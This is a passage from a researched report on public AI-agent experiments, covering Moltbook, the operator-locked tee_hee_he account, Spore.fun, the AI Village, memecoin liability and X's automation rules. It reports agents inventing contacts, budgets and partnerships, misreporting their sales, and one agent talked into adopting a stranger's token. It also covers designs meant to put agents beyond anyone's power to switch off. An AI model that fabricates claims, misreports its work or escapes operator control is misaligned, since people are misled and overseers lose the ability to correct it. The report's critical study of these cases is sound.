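An agent may also choose not to post. If it posts at a random fraction *p* of its heartbeats, the coefficient for the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at a quarter of its heartbeats has a coefficient of 0.87, close to the value for the first author of the manifestos against humanity. Such an agent would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. The agents that the method classifies as autonomous therefore tend to be those that make the fewest decisions about when to post.

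Regular timing shows only that the posts were timed automatically. The owner may have told the agent to advertise a token in every post, or may have written the posts in advance. The accounts that Li labels autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that visits every four hours makes only six visits a day. Many of these accounts must have posted several times per visit or followed a different schedule set by a person or program.

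Four accounts in the same data wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of those Li had collected by 5 February, and nearly all on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li reasonably concludes that scripts were running all four in a deliberate flooding campaign. 10a Labs also found bursts of spam that reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. People were behind these campaigns, though no one was choosing when each message appeared.

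### What agents did without a prompt for each post

The case for automation rests largely on the volume of activity. By 6 October 2026, De Marzo and colleagues had collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. They admit that they cannot verify how autonomous the agents were, but argue that people could not plausibly have directed so many interactions. The two weeks Li studied contain only about 5% of those posts. The site was most famous then and people had the most reason to interfere, so people could have prompted a much smaller share of the activity by the summer.

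*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of one every three and a half minutes around the clock, which is too many for a person to have typed by hand. But volume is weak evidence of who wrote the few posts that became famous, because an owner can easily write one good post and leave the agent to produce the next thousand. De Marzo and colleagues excluded from their analysis the posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the comments they had stored.

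Luo and colleagues looked for the owners' influence in the text instead. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared the two on 43 measures, such as how often each mentioned cryptocurrency, how angry they sounded and how long their sentences were. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users. This held even when the agent had no public description. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to resemble them in others.

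The researchers think agents pick up much of this in everyday use, by reading their owners' files and messages. This is plausible, but an agent without a public description can still have a detailed personality file that outsiders cannot see. Some owners may also have written posts themselves, although the researchers report that testing for this did not change their results on privacy.

Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of agents had revealed personal information about their owners, including their jobs, health and finances. This is the best evidence that owners were not checking posts. An owner who approved every post, as Ayrey reportedly did at one stage, would probably have stopped many of these disclosures. A language model identified them, and some agents may have invented the details, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if people were writing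 or approving most of the posts.

De Marzo and colleagues studied the agents as a group and found that attention faded much as it does on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post attracting new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. A feed that favours new posts could produce this pattern whoever is commenting. The voting pattern was more distinctive, because a Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes, compared with roughly ten times as many on Reddit. The difference persisted for months and remained after the researchers accounted for downvotes, the author's standing and contentious subjects. Its cause is unknown, but thousands of owners are unlikely to have been coordinating it.

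The conversations were shallow. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the posting was social or an "as-if performance". According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, summarises research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that won upvotes. The disagreement matters for claims that agents learn to gain influence, and there is little evidence so far that they did so on Moltbook.

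### Who got the attention

A small share of posts received most of the attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study that found the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that the 0.5% of posts with at least 100 comments received about 62% of all comments, though spam inflated the largest discussions.

These numbers describe posts rather than accounts. Many accounts seem to have had one popular post and then faded from view. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that no accounts stayed influential for long and that agents did not settle on the same figures to refer to. Moltbook seems to have had no equivalent of Truth Terminal or aixbt, both of which kept large audiences for months.

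10a Labs found that posts about philosophy and identity drew far more engagement on average than technical ones. In Li's data, posts that followed the site's suggested topics averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. The suggested topics may have been good ones, or agents with the same instruction file may have been inclined to upvote posts that followed it.

Votes are a poor measure of influence on Moltbook because anyone could create voting accounts in bulk during the site's first days. In the database that Wiz found exposed, an agent called KingMolt had 502,223 karma points, the site's score for approval from other agents, but only 18 followers.

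## Trials in which agents ran accounts under known conditions

Because anyone could post as an agent on Moltbook, researchers had to infer from timing and text what people had done. Other experimenters set the conditions before their agents posted anything. The makers of the tee_hee_he account locked themselves out of it and published proof that they had. Sage, a charity that runs a long experiment called the AI Village, kept control of its agents but made nearly everything they did public.

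### An account whose makers had no password

People from the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, an Ethereum blockchain research organisation, launched the account tee_hee_he on X on 29 October 2024. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* presents the account as an answer to Truth Terminal, whose followers had to take its operator's word for how it was run. An operator's promise to stay out of an account gives little assurance, because people can't deliberately forget a password.

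The makers therefore ran tee_hee_he in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The proof relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the program's files. Changing even one character of the program produces a completely different hash. The hardware puts the hash on a certificate and signs it with a key that can be traced to Intel, the manufacturer. Outsiders can then calculate the hash of the published program. If it matches the hash on the certificate, they can read the code and know what the machine is doing.

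The program gave the X account a new password that no person ever saw and closed the other ways into the account. It produced the certificate, which included the account's name, only after taking these steps. It also created the private key for an Ethereum wallet and kept the key in the protected memory. From then on, the program posted every 30 minutes.

After seven days, the program would reveal the login to an administrator so that the makers could recover the account or hand it to another AI. The agent could make 336 posts in that time, at one every half hour. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on giving agents a cryptographic identity, concludes that no developer could act as the agent during the run. Once the administrator had seen the password, the certificate was no longer evidence of who wrote new posts, so anyone who discovered the account in mid-November had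 to trust the makers.

The six questions about autonomy have unusually clear answers for that week:

| Question | Answer during the first seven days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the training data? | Whoever trained the model | Outside the proof |
| Who wrote the text? | A model, following instructions from the makers | Trust in OpenRouter, the outside service that handled requests to the model |
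| Who selected it? | Nobody, after the launch | Published code and certificate |
| Who pressed publish? | The program | Published code and certificate |
| Who controls the login? | The program, though X could still close the account | Published code and certificate |
| Who holds the private key? | The program | Published code and certificate |

The biggest gap is that the model ran outside the protected machine. The makers acknowledged that they relied on OpenRouter to pass on each request and reply faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could in principle have rewritten the posts without affecting the certificate.

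The makers also wrote the program, including the instructions for the model. The certificate shows that they didn't change it later, but they could have tried several versions in private and launched the funniest. This would still be curation, but of whole characters instead of single posts. The makers could also end the experiment at any time, since the agent ran on one machine and they could "simply pull the power plug".

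Such a certificate proves that nobody is interfering with a program, but readers of the code have to judge whether the program makes any interesting decisions. A program that posts a list of slogans written by a person could have the same certificate as tee_hee_he. According to Nous Research, an AI that can't show a certificate is "just a sophisticated puppet", but an operator without one may still be leaving the model alone.

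Few followers are likely to have read it. The makers' article had the placeholder "TODO" where it should have linked to the certificate and the program files, although a link near the end led to the measurement. Buyers didn't wait for an audit either. Phala, the company whose software tee_hee_he ran on, reports in *truth of AI Agent* that the makers announced the agent at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time and that a stranger created a memecoin called TEE at 4:45. The token passed 40 million, presumably dollars of market capitalization, within six hours, according to the headline of ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*. The account could have published only about a dozen posts by then.

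The makers said they had no connection with any token, but the speculation still spoiled a potentially useful comparison. No operator discarded tee_hee_he's dull posts, so its following might have shown how popular a model's unselected writing is. But a token was on sale 34 minutes after the announcement, which gave many followers another reason to follow the account.

### Spore.fun and agents that lived on token sales

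Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of Phala developed with the Eliza framework, took the idea of a locked machine further by having agents pay for themselves and breed. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains the rules of this "hunger games for AI agents". Each agent had a token. Agents that did badly died out, while an agent whose token reached a fully diluted valuation (its price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist) of 500,000 could produce two "children". Holders of the parent's token voted on what the children would be like and do.

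Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong presented *Spore in the Wild*, a case study of Spore.fun, at a 2025 conference on artificial life. Its full title, listed in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), calls Spore.fun an "open-environment evolution experiment" because the agents dealt with real traders and social media users rather than a simulation. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites the case study as evidence that agents can already hold their own wallets and social accounts and pay for their own computing, with "no human able to reach in and stop them".

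The last part of this claim is doubtful, since an agent that covers its costs from token income stops when people stop buying the token. This can happen without anyone using the private key. An agent that relied on such income during the boom would have struggled to cover its costs after agent tokens crashed. Whoever runs the machines can also switch them off, although spreading an agent over many machines would make this harder than it was with tee_hee_he.

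People also decided which agents bred, and only a few people were needed. On the hypothetical bonding curve used earlier, which starts with a nominal $5,000 and a billion tokens, the total valuation rises with the square of the money reserve. The reserve therefore has to grow tenfold to raise the valuation a hundredfold, from $5,000 to $500,000, so buyers must put in $45,000. Spore.fun's numbers may have been different, but on such a curve one rich fan could pay for an agent to breed and then sell the tokens back for nearly the same amount, provided nobody else sold first.

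The agents were therefore under pressure to please memecoin buyers, who also voted on the traits of the next generation. This is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* suggests that such agents could in theory evolve ideas faster than humans can. That would require the market to reward good ideas, and the history of GOAT and Fartcoin gives little reason to expect it to.

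### How the AI Village works

The AI Village has run every weekday since April 2025. It began as a smaller version of a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give each of 100 agents a computer and broadcast what they did. Sage set up four agents and gave them a shared goal, such as raising money for charity.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a loop much like Eliza's, except that the model operates a whole computer. It can click, type or message the other agents in a group chat, and it gets a new screenshot after each action. About every 40 actions, the software prompts the model to write down what it will need later, because only these notes remain when the session restarts. Agents sometimes leave out important things. One stopped recording that it had a Twitter account and never posted there again.

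Each agent also has an email address and full internet access. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that between April and December 2025 Sage gave 16 goals to 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The agents worked two hours a day at first, three from July and four from October. By June 2026 there were more than 15 agents, and the project cost about $10,000 a month.

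Viewers can watch the agents live, read their notes, messages and summaries of their reasoning, and see when staff step in. No such record exists of the operator's role in Truth Terminal.

### Money and audiences in 2025

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium in 30 days. That is $33 for each hour the Village was running, or about $8 per agent per hour.

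Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, posted on Twitter, answered questions from the public and sent a press release. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no apparent reason until Sage replaced it. The other agents spent much of their time writing unnecessary progress trackers and reports.

At the time, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Viewers helped the agents get past obstacles, and also asked for a four-day Warsaw itinerary and suggested an OnlyFans page. When Claude tried to thank the donors, it made up an email address and kept debugging the failed message until a person explained that the address did not exist. Most of the donations came from viewers, who had come to see an experiment with AI.

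In May the agents took on the harder goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story, made slides and a sign-up form, and advertised the event. Twenty-three people came to it on 18 June in Dolores Park, San Francisco.

The *Season 2 Recap* on AI Digest, where Sage publishes its results, shows how much help the agents needed to hold the event. OpenAI's o3 had invented a budget for renting a venue, and after 26 days the agents had sent a total of eight emails to venues. One venue asked for $7,500. Staff eventually told the agents to pick a park. Sage supplied someone to stream the event, and Larissa Schiavo, who had answered a tweet from Claude, hosted it and read the slides aloud.

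o3 also referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The other agents repeated the claim in their notes and searched for the list for four days, even after several people told them there was no such thing. A single false statement can go a long way in a group of models, since each copy in the chat or the notes looks like confirmation to the others.

The third goal was a contest to see which agent could make the most profit from an online shop. In AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), Sage's Adam Binksmith announced the results after checking the agents' accounts with Printful, a company that prints and ships products to order:

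| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

The four shops made $255 in three weeks. Claude Opus 4 promoted its shop with more than 25 articles, which included claims of a mysterious 38.5% discount. o3 went through the checkout, found no discount and published that finding in an article. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out), found the cause of technical problems and bought some of the products. They also gave the agents false market reports about a boom in squirrel merchandise, and two of the four agents changed their designs.

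Gemini 2.5 Pro had so much trouble with its computer, mostly because it was misclicking, that it published an article called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". The agents also sold most of their T-shirts in a single size because they misunderstood Printful's order form, and one customer received an extra-small shirt that did not fit.

The contest shows that even a complete record of what an agent wrote needs checking, because it can be wrong about what the agent did. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary that another Claude model wrote from the logs, reports that Opus had 40 orders, o3 had no sales and Gemini never managed to list a product. Binksmith's figures differ for all three. The agents had misread their order pages, and the summary repeated their mistakes.

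In November, with the chat closed to viewers, each agent started a Substack newsletter. The most popular one, by Claude Opus 4.5, got 98 subscribers in a week and had 106 about two months later. According to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), several readers had long exchanges with the agents about consciousness, but the agents abandoned much of the blogging to help o3 repair software unrelated to the goal.

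The agents did much worse with people who weren't already following the experiment. In October they emailed more than 50 charities and other organisations about a website they had built to help people find welfare benefits, and AI Digest reports no replies. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for this project and for a puzzle game. Most contained false claims, such as partnerships that the other organisations had never agreed to. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

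Sage later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The count excludes false claims where the summary showed no such intention, including most of those about partnerships.

The Village's agents attracted far fewer followers than the accounts described earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just over 400 Twitter followers in June 2025, after more than two months and over 100 posts, while Truth Terminal had about 8,000 at the end of its first week. Unlike the Village's agents, Truth Terminal had Andreessen's attention and an operator who picked its best lines. The agents also had duller instructions and were more polite, so curation may explain only part of the gap.

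### Newer models, smaller crowds

Sage repeated two of the goals in 2026 with more capable models. They did worse on both.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised for charity | $1,984 | $510 |
| Followers on Twitter during the fundraiser | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10, for GPT-5.4 |
| People at the live event | 23 | 15 |
| Venue | Public park | Rented hall for about 150 |

The second fundraiser, held in the spring, raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. The agents made 29 web pages, two videos, two games and a poem that donors could unlock at $500. The agents had been celebrating for weeks because they thought the previous year's total was $232. They had seen only one of the donation pages, and a staff member corrected them.

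*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the result mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other agents. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a blogging site for AIs that had 37 writers.

A new rule may have mattered too. During the 2026 fundraiser, agents needed staff permission before contacting strangers or posting on sites meant for people, and approvals were slow. The 2025 agents could send a press release to anyone. Sage introduced the rule because agents overestimated how much people would value hearing from them. The rule seems reasonable after the 300 emails, but it put the newer agents at a disadvantage.

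One viewer, known as Minuteandone, provided some of the help in 2026. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone said that it could. Minuteandone also found broken links and pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letters were misleading because they didn't really come from the agents.

The live event on 13 June was better organised than the one in the park. Sage gave the agents five days and the help of Larissa Schiavo, who was now the official organiser. She signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) reports that the number of people planning to come rose to 37 after AI Digest sent its newsletter and eventually passed 70, of whom 15 turned up. One agent missed its cue because it was rewriting its notes, and another went silent twice. When a guest held up a coat hanger, one agent identified it as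 a utility knife, another as a strap and a third as a blank white rectangle, all with equal confidence.

Newer models usually did better on tasks whose results didn't depend on an audience. In a chess tournament in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 got through 15 games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8. Opus 4.5 also made 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with 8 by the older model. GPT-5.2 did not invent budgets and phone numbers as o3 had. The agents of 2026 could also produce working websites and videos within days, which the first four agents could not have done.

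More output did not bring a larger audience. In May 2026 Sage asked each agent to run a YouTube channel with between one and ten videos and to put quality first. Several uploaded ten on the first day. Tekofsky told them this was "the opposite of what this week's goal was about" and limited them to one a day. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had still published more than forty by the end of the week, and singles out a video with 76 views as a success. Sage had told the agents not to promote their work, so the low view counts are weak evidence of how well they could have promoted it.

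Lack of attention was probably a bigger obstacle to fundraising in 2025 than lack of ability, since the newer, more capable agents did not raise more money. Anyone's models can now make a website or a video at almost no cost, but the number of people willing to look has not grown with the supply. The second AI fundraiser also lacked the novelty that had made the first one news.

### Few runs, friendly viewers and active operators

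This explanation rests on one pair of fundraisers and one pair of events. With only 17 donors in 2026, a single gift of $1,500 would have reversed the comparison. Each model also runs in the Village as one long-running agent, and its old notes influence everything it does later. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its notes that its computer was full of bugs, then treated its next misclick as another bug. A fresh copy of the same model might have sold more T-shirts. Tekofsky therefore describes the results as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often.

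The viewers are a more serious problem for judging whether agents can win over the public. Most of the people who donated, bought stickers and came to the park had heard of the agents through the experiment, and some were paying for the fun of taking part. An agent without a website broadcasting its efforts would lack these supporters and would probably get less support. Sage could measure the effect by giving the same goal to agents outside the Village without publicizing them, but this would conflict with its policy of protecting people from unwanted messages.

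Staff intervene less than they used to. In 2026 they typically send a message with the goal and then one to four more over a 20-hour week, which is far less control than choosing every post. But they also set the goals and decide on requests to contact people, and they curate the line-up to some extent. They have removed agents that couldn't use the tools or disrupted the others, and they retired o3 after months of false information.

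Sage checked whether its software was holding the agents back by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran on different software. Over four months, it noticed no major difference between the two. Software made for a particular job, such as selling T-shirts, could still have produced better results. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* mentions recent work that argues for studying agents over long periods in rich, realistic settings because this is how companies will use them. The Village allows this kind of study, but no year of it can be repeated.

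### Other public trials in 2026

Comparable projects are hard to find. *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports finding only a handful of operations in which an agent had a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could inspect. The operators of many other projects called them autonomous without showing what the machine could decide or who was responsible when it went wrong, and most had published no history of mistakes.

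Beacon Bot is an AI agent that helps the journalist Nicholas Zinner run a daily newsletter called Future Shock. Zinner decides what to publish and is responsible for it, while the agent does much of the routine work. In their first three days, they accidentally put their production database into the site's code repository, and their software treated GitHub's login page as a list of popular projects. Six months later, the newsletter was still coming out every day. Because Zinner acts as editor, the project doesn't test whether an agent can build an audience without one.

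Lobstar Wilde had a target of $1 million and came closer to a public trial of making money, but the crash before its big gift makes it a poor test of the model's trading skill.

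## Who owns the money and who can close the account

Lobstar Wilde could send its tokens to a stranger, but it never legally owned them. Only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can own property, sign a contract or go to court. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study of people who build agents on blockchains, points out that AI agents are not legal persons. Nobody can sue an agent or charge it with a crime.

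### Whose wallet it is

Anyone with a wallet's private key can spend the money in it, including a burglar who copied the key, but having the key doesn't give them a right to the money. When fans sent tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet, they presumably meant to give them to the AI, which could not legally accept a gift. No court appears to have decided such a case. A court might decide that the tokens belonged to Ayrey, or that he had to use them for whatever the donors had in mind. If he died or went bankrupt, that decision would affect whether his heirs or creditors could claim them.

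Ayrey has been clearer about who controls the wallet. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he said he managed it himself and would move it to a trust or something similar. He also promised not to change its holdings until there was a transparent process for governing them. His statement is better evidence of who holds the private key than outsiders' guesses, although it still comes from the operator. He added that he had not traded his own GOAT since the hype began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for it to be fair.

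The statement contradicts a common description of Truth Terminal, which Hu and colleagues themselves repeat, that it independently managed its own crypto wallet. CryptoRank's claim that people control the wallets of all AI agents is also wrong, because tee_hee_he's program held its own key for a week.

Holding the key to its own wallet does not make an agent autonomous, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026. The survey distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", an agent's ability to work out for itself what to do, from "execution autonomy", which means that nobody can stop it from running. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the model more capable and the operator can still shut down the server. The survey also notes that agents don't need a blockchain to make payments, since they can use ordinary financial services through software.

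### Truth Terminal's foundation

Ayrey's plans for a legal body have changed several times. His first idea was "a trust or similar". Hu and colleagues report that he then considered a charitable trust that would hold the assets, with a board of trustees to guide the AI's development. In January 2025 he had reportedly set up a foundation with human custodians, but in October 2025 *An AI became a crypto millionaire* described him as still building a foundation, a non-profit meant to secure Truth Terminal's autonomy until governments give AIs legal rights.

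Nobody appears to have published a registration, a founding document or a list of trustees for the foundation, so outsiders can't tell whether it legally exists and in which country, or whether it owns the tokens. The Fartcoin that moved to a new address in January 2025 may belong to the foundation or may still be Ayrey's responsibility.

The legal form determines who controls the assets. In a trust, the trustees own the assets and must use them for the people or purposes named in its founding document. In New Zealand, as in England, a trust for a purpose generally has to be charitable. A trust for the benefit of Truth Terminal would probably fail because software can't be a beneficiary, while one for research or education would be more likely to succeed. A company could own the tokens outright, and its directors would decide what to do with them.

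Under any of these arrangements, the founding document could make the model an influential adviser by requiring the people in charge to consult it. They would still be answerable for what they did, so they would have to refuse a request from it that was illegal or would waste the assets.

According to the October 2025 article, in practice Ayrey lets Truth Terminal make decisions by asking what it wants and then trying to do it. The answers depend on how he words the question and, if he still selects branches, on which answer he picks.

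### Who answers for promoting a token

Someone who bought GOAT near its peak might try to sue the token's creator, the launch platform or the operator of the account that endorsed it. American law offers the buyer little help against any of them.

Securities law would have been the most powerful tool because it requires sellers to register what they sell and disclose the risks. It covers shares, bonds and "investment contracts". Under the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

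In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US investment regulator, concluded that typical memecoins fail this test. According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, promoters don't pool buyers' money to develop a business, and any profit comes from speculation and market mood. Sellers therefore don't have to register, and federal securities law doesn't protect buyers. A footnote covers a role close to Truth Terminal's. If promoters mostly just hype a coin on social media and get it listed on exchanges, buyers probably can't claim that they expected to profit from the promoters' work.

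The statement has no legal force, and it excludes products labeled as memecoins merely to escape the law. It leaves fraud to other agencies and to other federal and state laws. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Latham, concluded that it was still unclear who would oversee memecoins.

The commission itself took a similar position in March 2026. Its interpretation in the Federal Register (2026) classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", which are not securities in themselves, but under it, someone can still sell one as part of an investment contract. This distinction could affect agent tokens. GOAT came with no promise that anybody would do anything, whereas ai16z came with a fund and a trading agent that was supposed to make money for it. A court applying the Howey test to such a token might have to decide whether an AI's trading counts as "the efforts of others",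 though the work of the people who built and ran the agent would more easily qualify.

A commentary on Mondaq adds that some collectibles may count as commodities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, another federal regulator, could then act against fraud and manipulation in their sale, as it has with other crypto assets that were not securities.

Buyers have also sued pump.fun, the platform on which GOAT and Fartcoin began. In two class actions filed in January 2025, the plaintiffs argued that its tokens were unregistered securities and that the platform was legally a seller of them. They alleged that it had collected nearly $500 million in fees, according to DLA Piper (2025). A judge merged the cases in June 2025. The plaintiffs then added claims under New York consumer law and RICO, a law against organised crime that lets private people sue over a pattern of offences such as fraud.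 According to Law360's *Aguilar v. Baton Corporation Ltd. d/b/a Pump.Fun et al*, the defendants asked the judge in March 2026 to throw out the latest complaint, in which the plaintiffs called pump.fun an illegal digital casino.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 31 August 2026 that the two tokens at issue, FRED and GRIFFAIN, were not securities because there was no common enterprise. According to Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit*, she reasoned that paying into a bonding curve doesn't by itself tie buyers' fortunes together. The plaintiffs described insiders who bought early and sold before the crash, which she called "the opposite of the shared fortunes a common venture requires". She also reasoned that the platform's fortunes didn't depend on buyers' profits, since it took 1% of every trade whether the trader won or lost.

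This reading of the test makes sense, because two traders on a bonding curve are not partners when one's profit is the other's loss. But it has the awkward consequence that the more a token's insiders profit at the expense of later buyers, the less likely the token is to be a security, and the less protection those buyers get.

Two plaintiffs can still pursue RICO claims against pump.fun's parent company, Baton, and three of its founders. The claims are based partly on public statements by its chief executive and partly on allegations that it moved money without registering. The plaintiffs can seek to recover fees and losses from how their trades were carried out, but not the much larger losses from falling prices, because they failed to show that the alleged offences directly caused those losses. The judge dismissed the companies and executives behind the Solana blockchain from the case.

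The suit also named 25 influencers who had promoted tokens. McMahon gave the plaintiffs' lawyers until 10 September to explain why she shouldn't dismiss those claims too. An AI-run account that endorses a token is more like these influencers than like the platform, so the outcome would help indicate how courts might treat operators like Ayrey.

Fraud law is the main alternative, and it usually requires a specific false statement. In *Azad v. Jenner* (2026), buyers of a memecoin launched by the former athlete Caitlyn Jenner based their fraud claim on a statement of 27 May 2024 that she would not relaunch it. The federal judge found that the coin was not a security and left the state-law claims for a state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Caitlyn Jenner Memecoin Not a Security, Court Says in Dismissal* (2026). Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT promised much less, and it's hard to see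 which sentence in it a buyer could prove false.

Using a model to write posts also makes intent harder to prove, since fraud generally requires someone who knew that the statement was untrue. An operator who lets a script publish can say he never read the post, but one who approves every post cannot. Operators who supervise less may therefore be harder to hold liable for fraud. They can still be liable under consumer law in places like New York, which forbids deceptive advertising even without an intention to deceive.

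That leaves the token's creator, who is often anonymous, as in GOAT's case. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* reports that in March 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit against the creator of a decentralised exchange over "scam tokens" issued by unidentified third parties. If the issuer can't be found and the marketplace isn't responsible, often nobody pays. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team considered itself legally responsible for whatever its agent did because it controlled whether the agent kept running, even though a stranger had launched the coin. His view is more cautious than the recent rulings require, but it would be reasonable advice for other operators.

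### X's rules for AI-run accounts

An operator answers to X long before any court gets involved. X's guidelines for developers require an automated account to display an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. It may not pose as a human. X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, set out what such an account may do:

| Action | Rule for automated accounts |
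|---|---|
| Original posts | Allowed, including for entertainment, unless they are spam |
| Replies | Only to people who have invited contact, and one per interaction; AI-written replies need X's prior written approval |
| Reposts | Allowed, but not in bulk |
| Likes | Banned |
| Follows | Not in bulk or aggressively |
| Direct messages | Only to people who have indicated that they want them |

The simulated Twitter user in *AgentMark* would soon break these rules by liking a post, and aixbt's automated replies would now need approval. X requires an operator to be responsible for the account, but none of the rules requires a person to read posts before publication.

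X also enforces some of its rules through its API, the interface that software uses to post. Since February 2026, an automated reply fails unless the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the account, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). People who type their own replies are unaffected. In July, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). That is about two and a half times the number of agents developers had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, though many of the removed accounts were probably ordinary spammers.

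In October, X began requiring suspicious accounts to prove that a human runs them (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Such a test can show that a person is available, but not who writes the posts. Ayrey could presumably pass it for Truth Terminal. The makers of tee_hee_he could not have passed it during the week when they had no way to log in. The test might therefore have failed an account with unusually strong evidence of machine control while passing a heavily curated one.

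### Eliza Labs against X

The most prominent fight over these powers involved Eliza Labs, the company behind the agent framework ElizaOS. Its founder, Shaw Walters, says that X invited the company to collaborate. CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* reports that the two companies met at X's headquarters in February 2025, and that X then demanded that Eliza buy a licence for $600,000 a year. Eliza was already paying more than $20,000. In June X suspended the company's and Walters's accounts.

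Eliza sued X in San Francisco in August. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions*, Eliza alleged that X had asked for detailed technical documents under the pretence of restoring the accounts, then launched copycat AI products. Eliza argued that X had illegally used a monopoly in short-form social media to keep out a competitor.

X first addressed where the case should be heard. In October a judge moved it to Texas because Eliza had accepted terms that specified the court for disputes, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025). To defend the suspension, X could have pointed to its contract with developers. The current version of X's *Developer Policy* requires an enterprise plan for larger uses and lets X permanently revoke access for violations. Eliza would have replied that a monopolist can't use a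 contract to crush a rival.

No court ruled on these arguments. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reports that the Texas court dismissed the case in December 2025 at Eliza's request. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so Eliza can't bring the same claims again. Any terms the companies agreed on do not appear to be public.

The suspension didn't affect anybody's private key. X can't take tokens out of a wallet, but it can cut off the posts that give people a reason to buy them, which is a serious threat to an agent that depends on attention. A company that supplies the agent's model through an API has similar power, although an operator can avoid that dependence by running a copy of an open model such as Llama. One interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* said that most agents today collapse when somebody cuts off their data or API access, even if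 their transactions run on a blockchain that nobody can halt.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

Hu and colleagues studied why people would build an agent beyond human control. They interviewed 13 people, mostly developers, founders and researchers working on decentralised AI, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten public talks and panels.

The main motive for letting agents hold their own keys was distrust of people. People who buy a token have to worry that its creator will suddenly sell a large holding, and one developer said an agent with its own keys won't do this. Another argued that depositors need cryptographic proof that nobody has hijacked the agent. Others valued continuity, because an agent can sign payments at any hour and carry out a group's decisions after the group's founders have left.

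The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because hardware can prove that a person isn't giving the orders, but people can still persuade the model to give bad ones, as happened with Lobstar Wilde. The interviewees knew this, and one described how strangers filled a Spore.fun agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. Locking out the operator doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, and it removes the person most likely to notice it.

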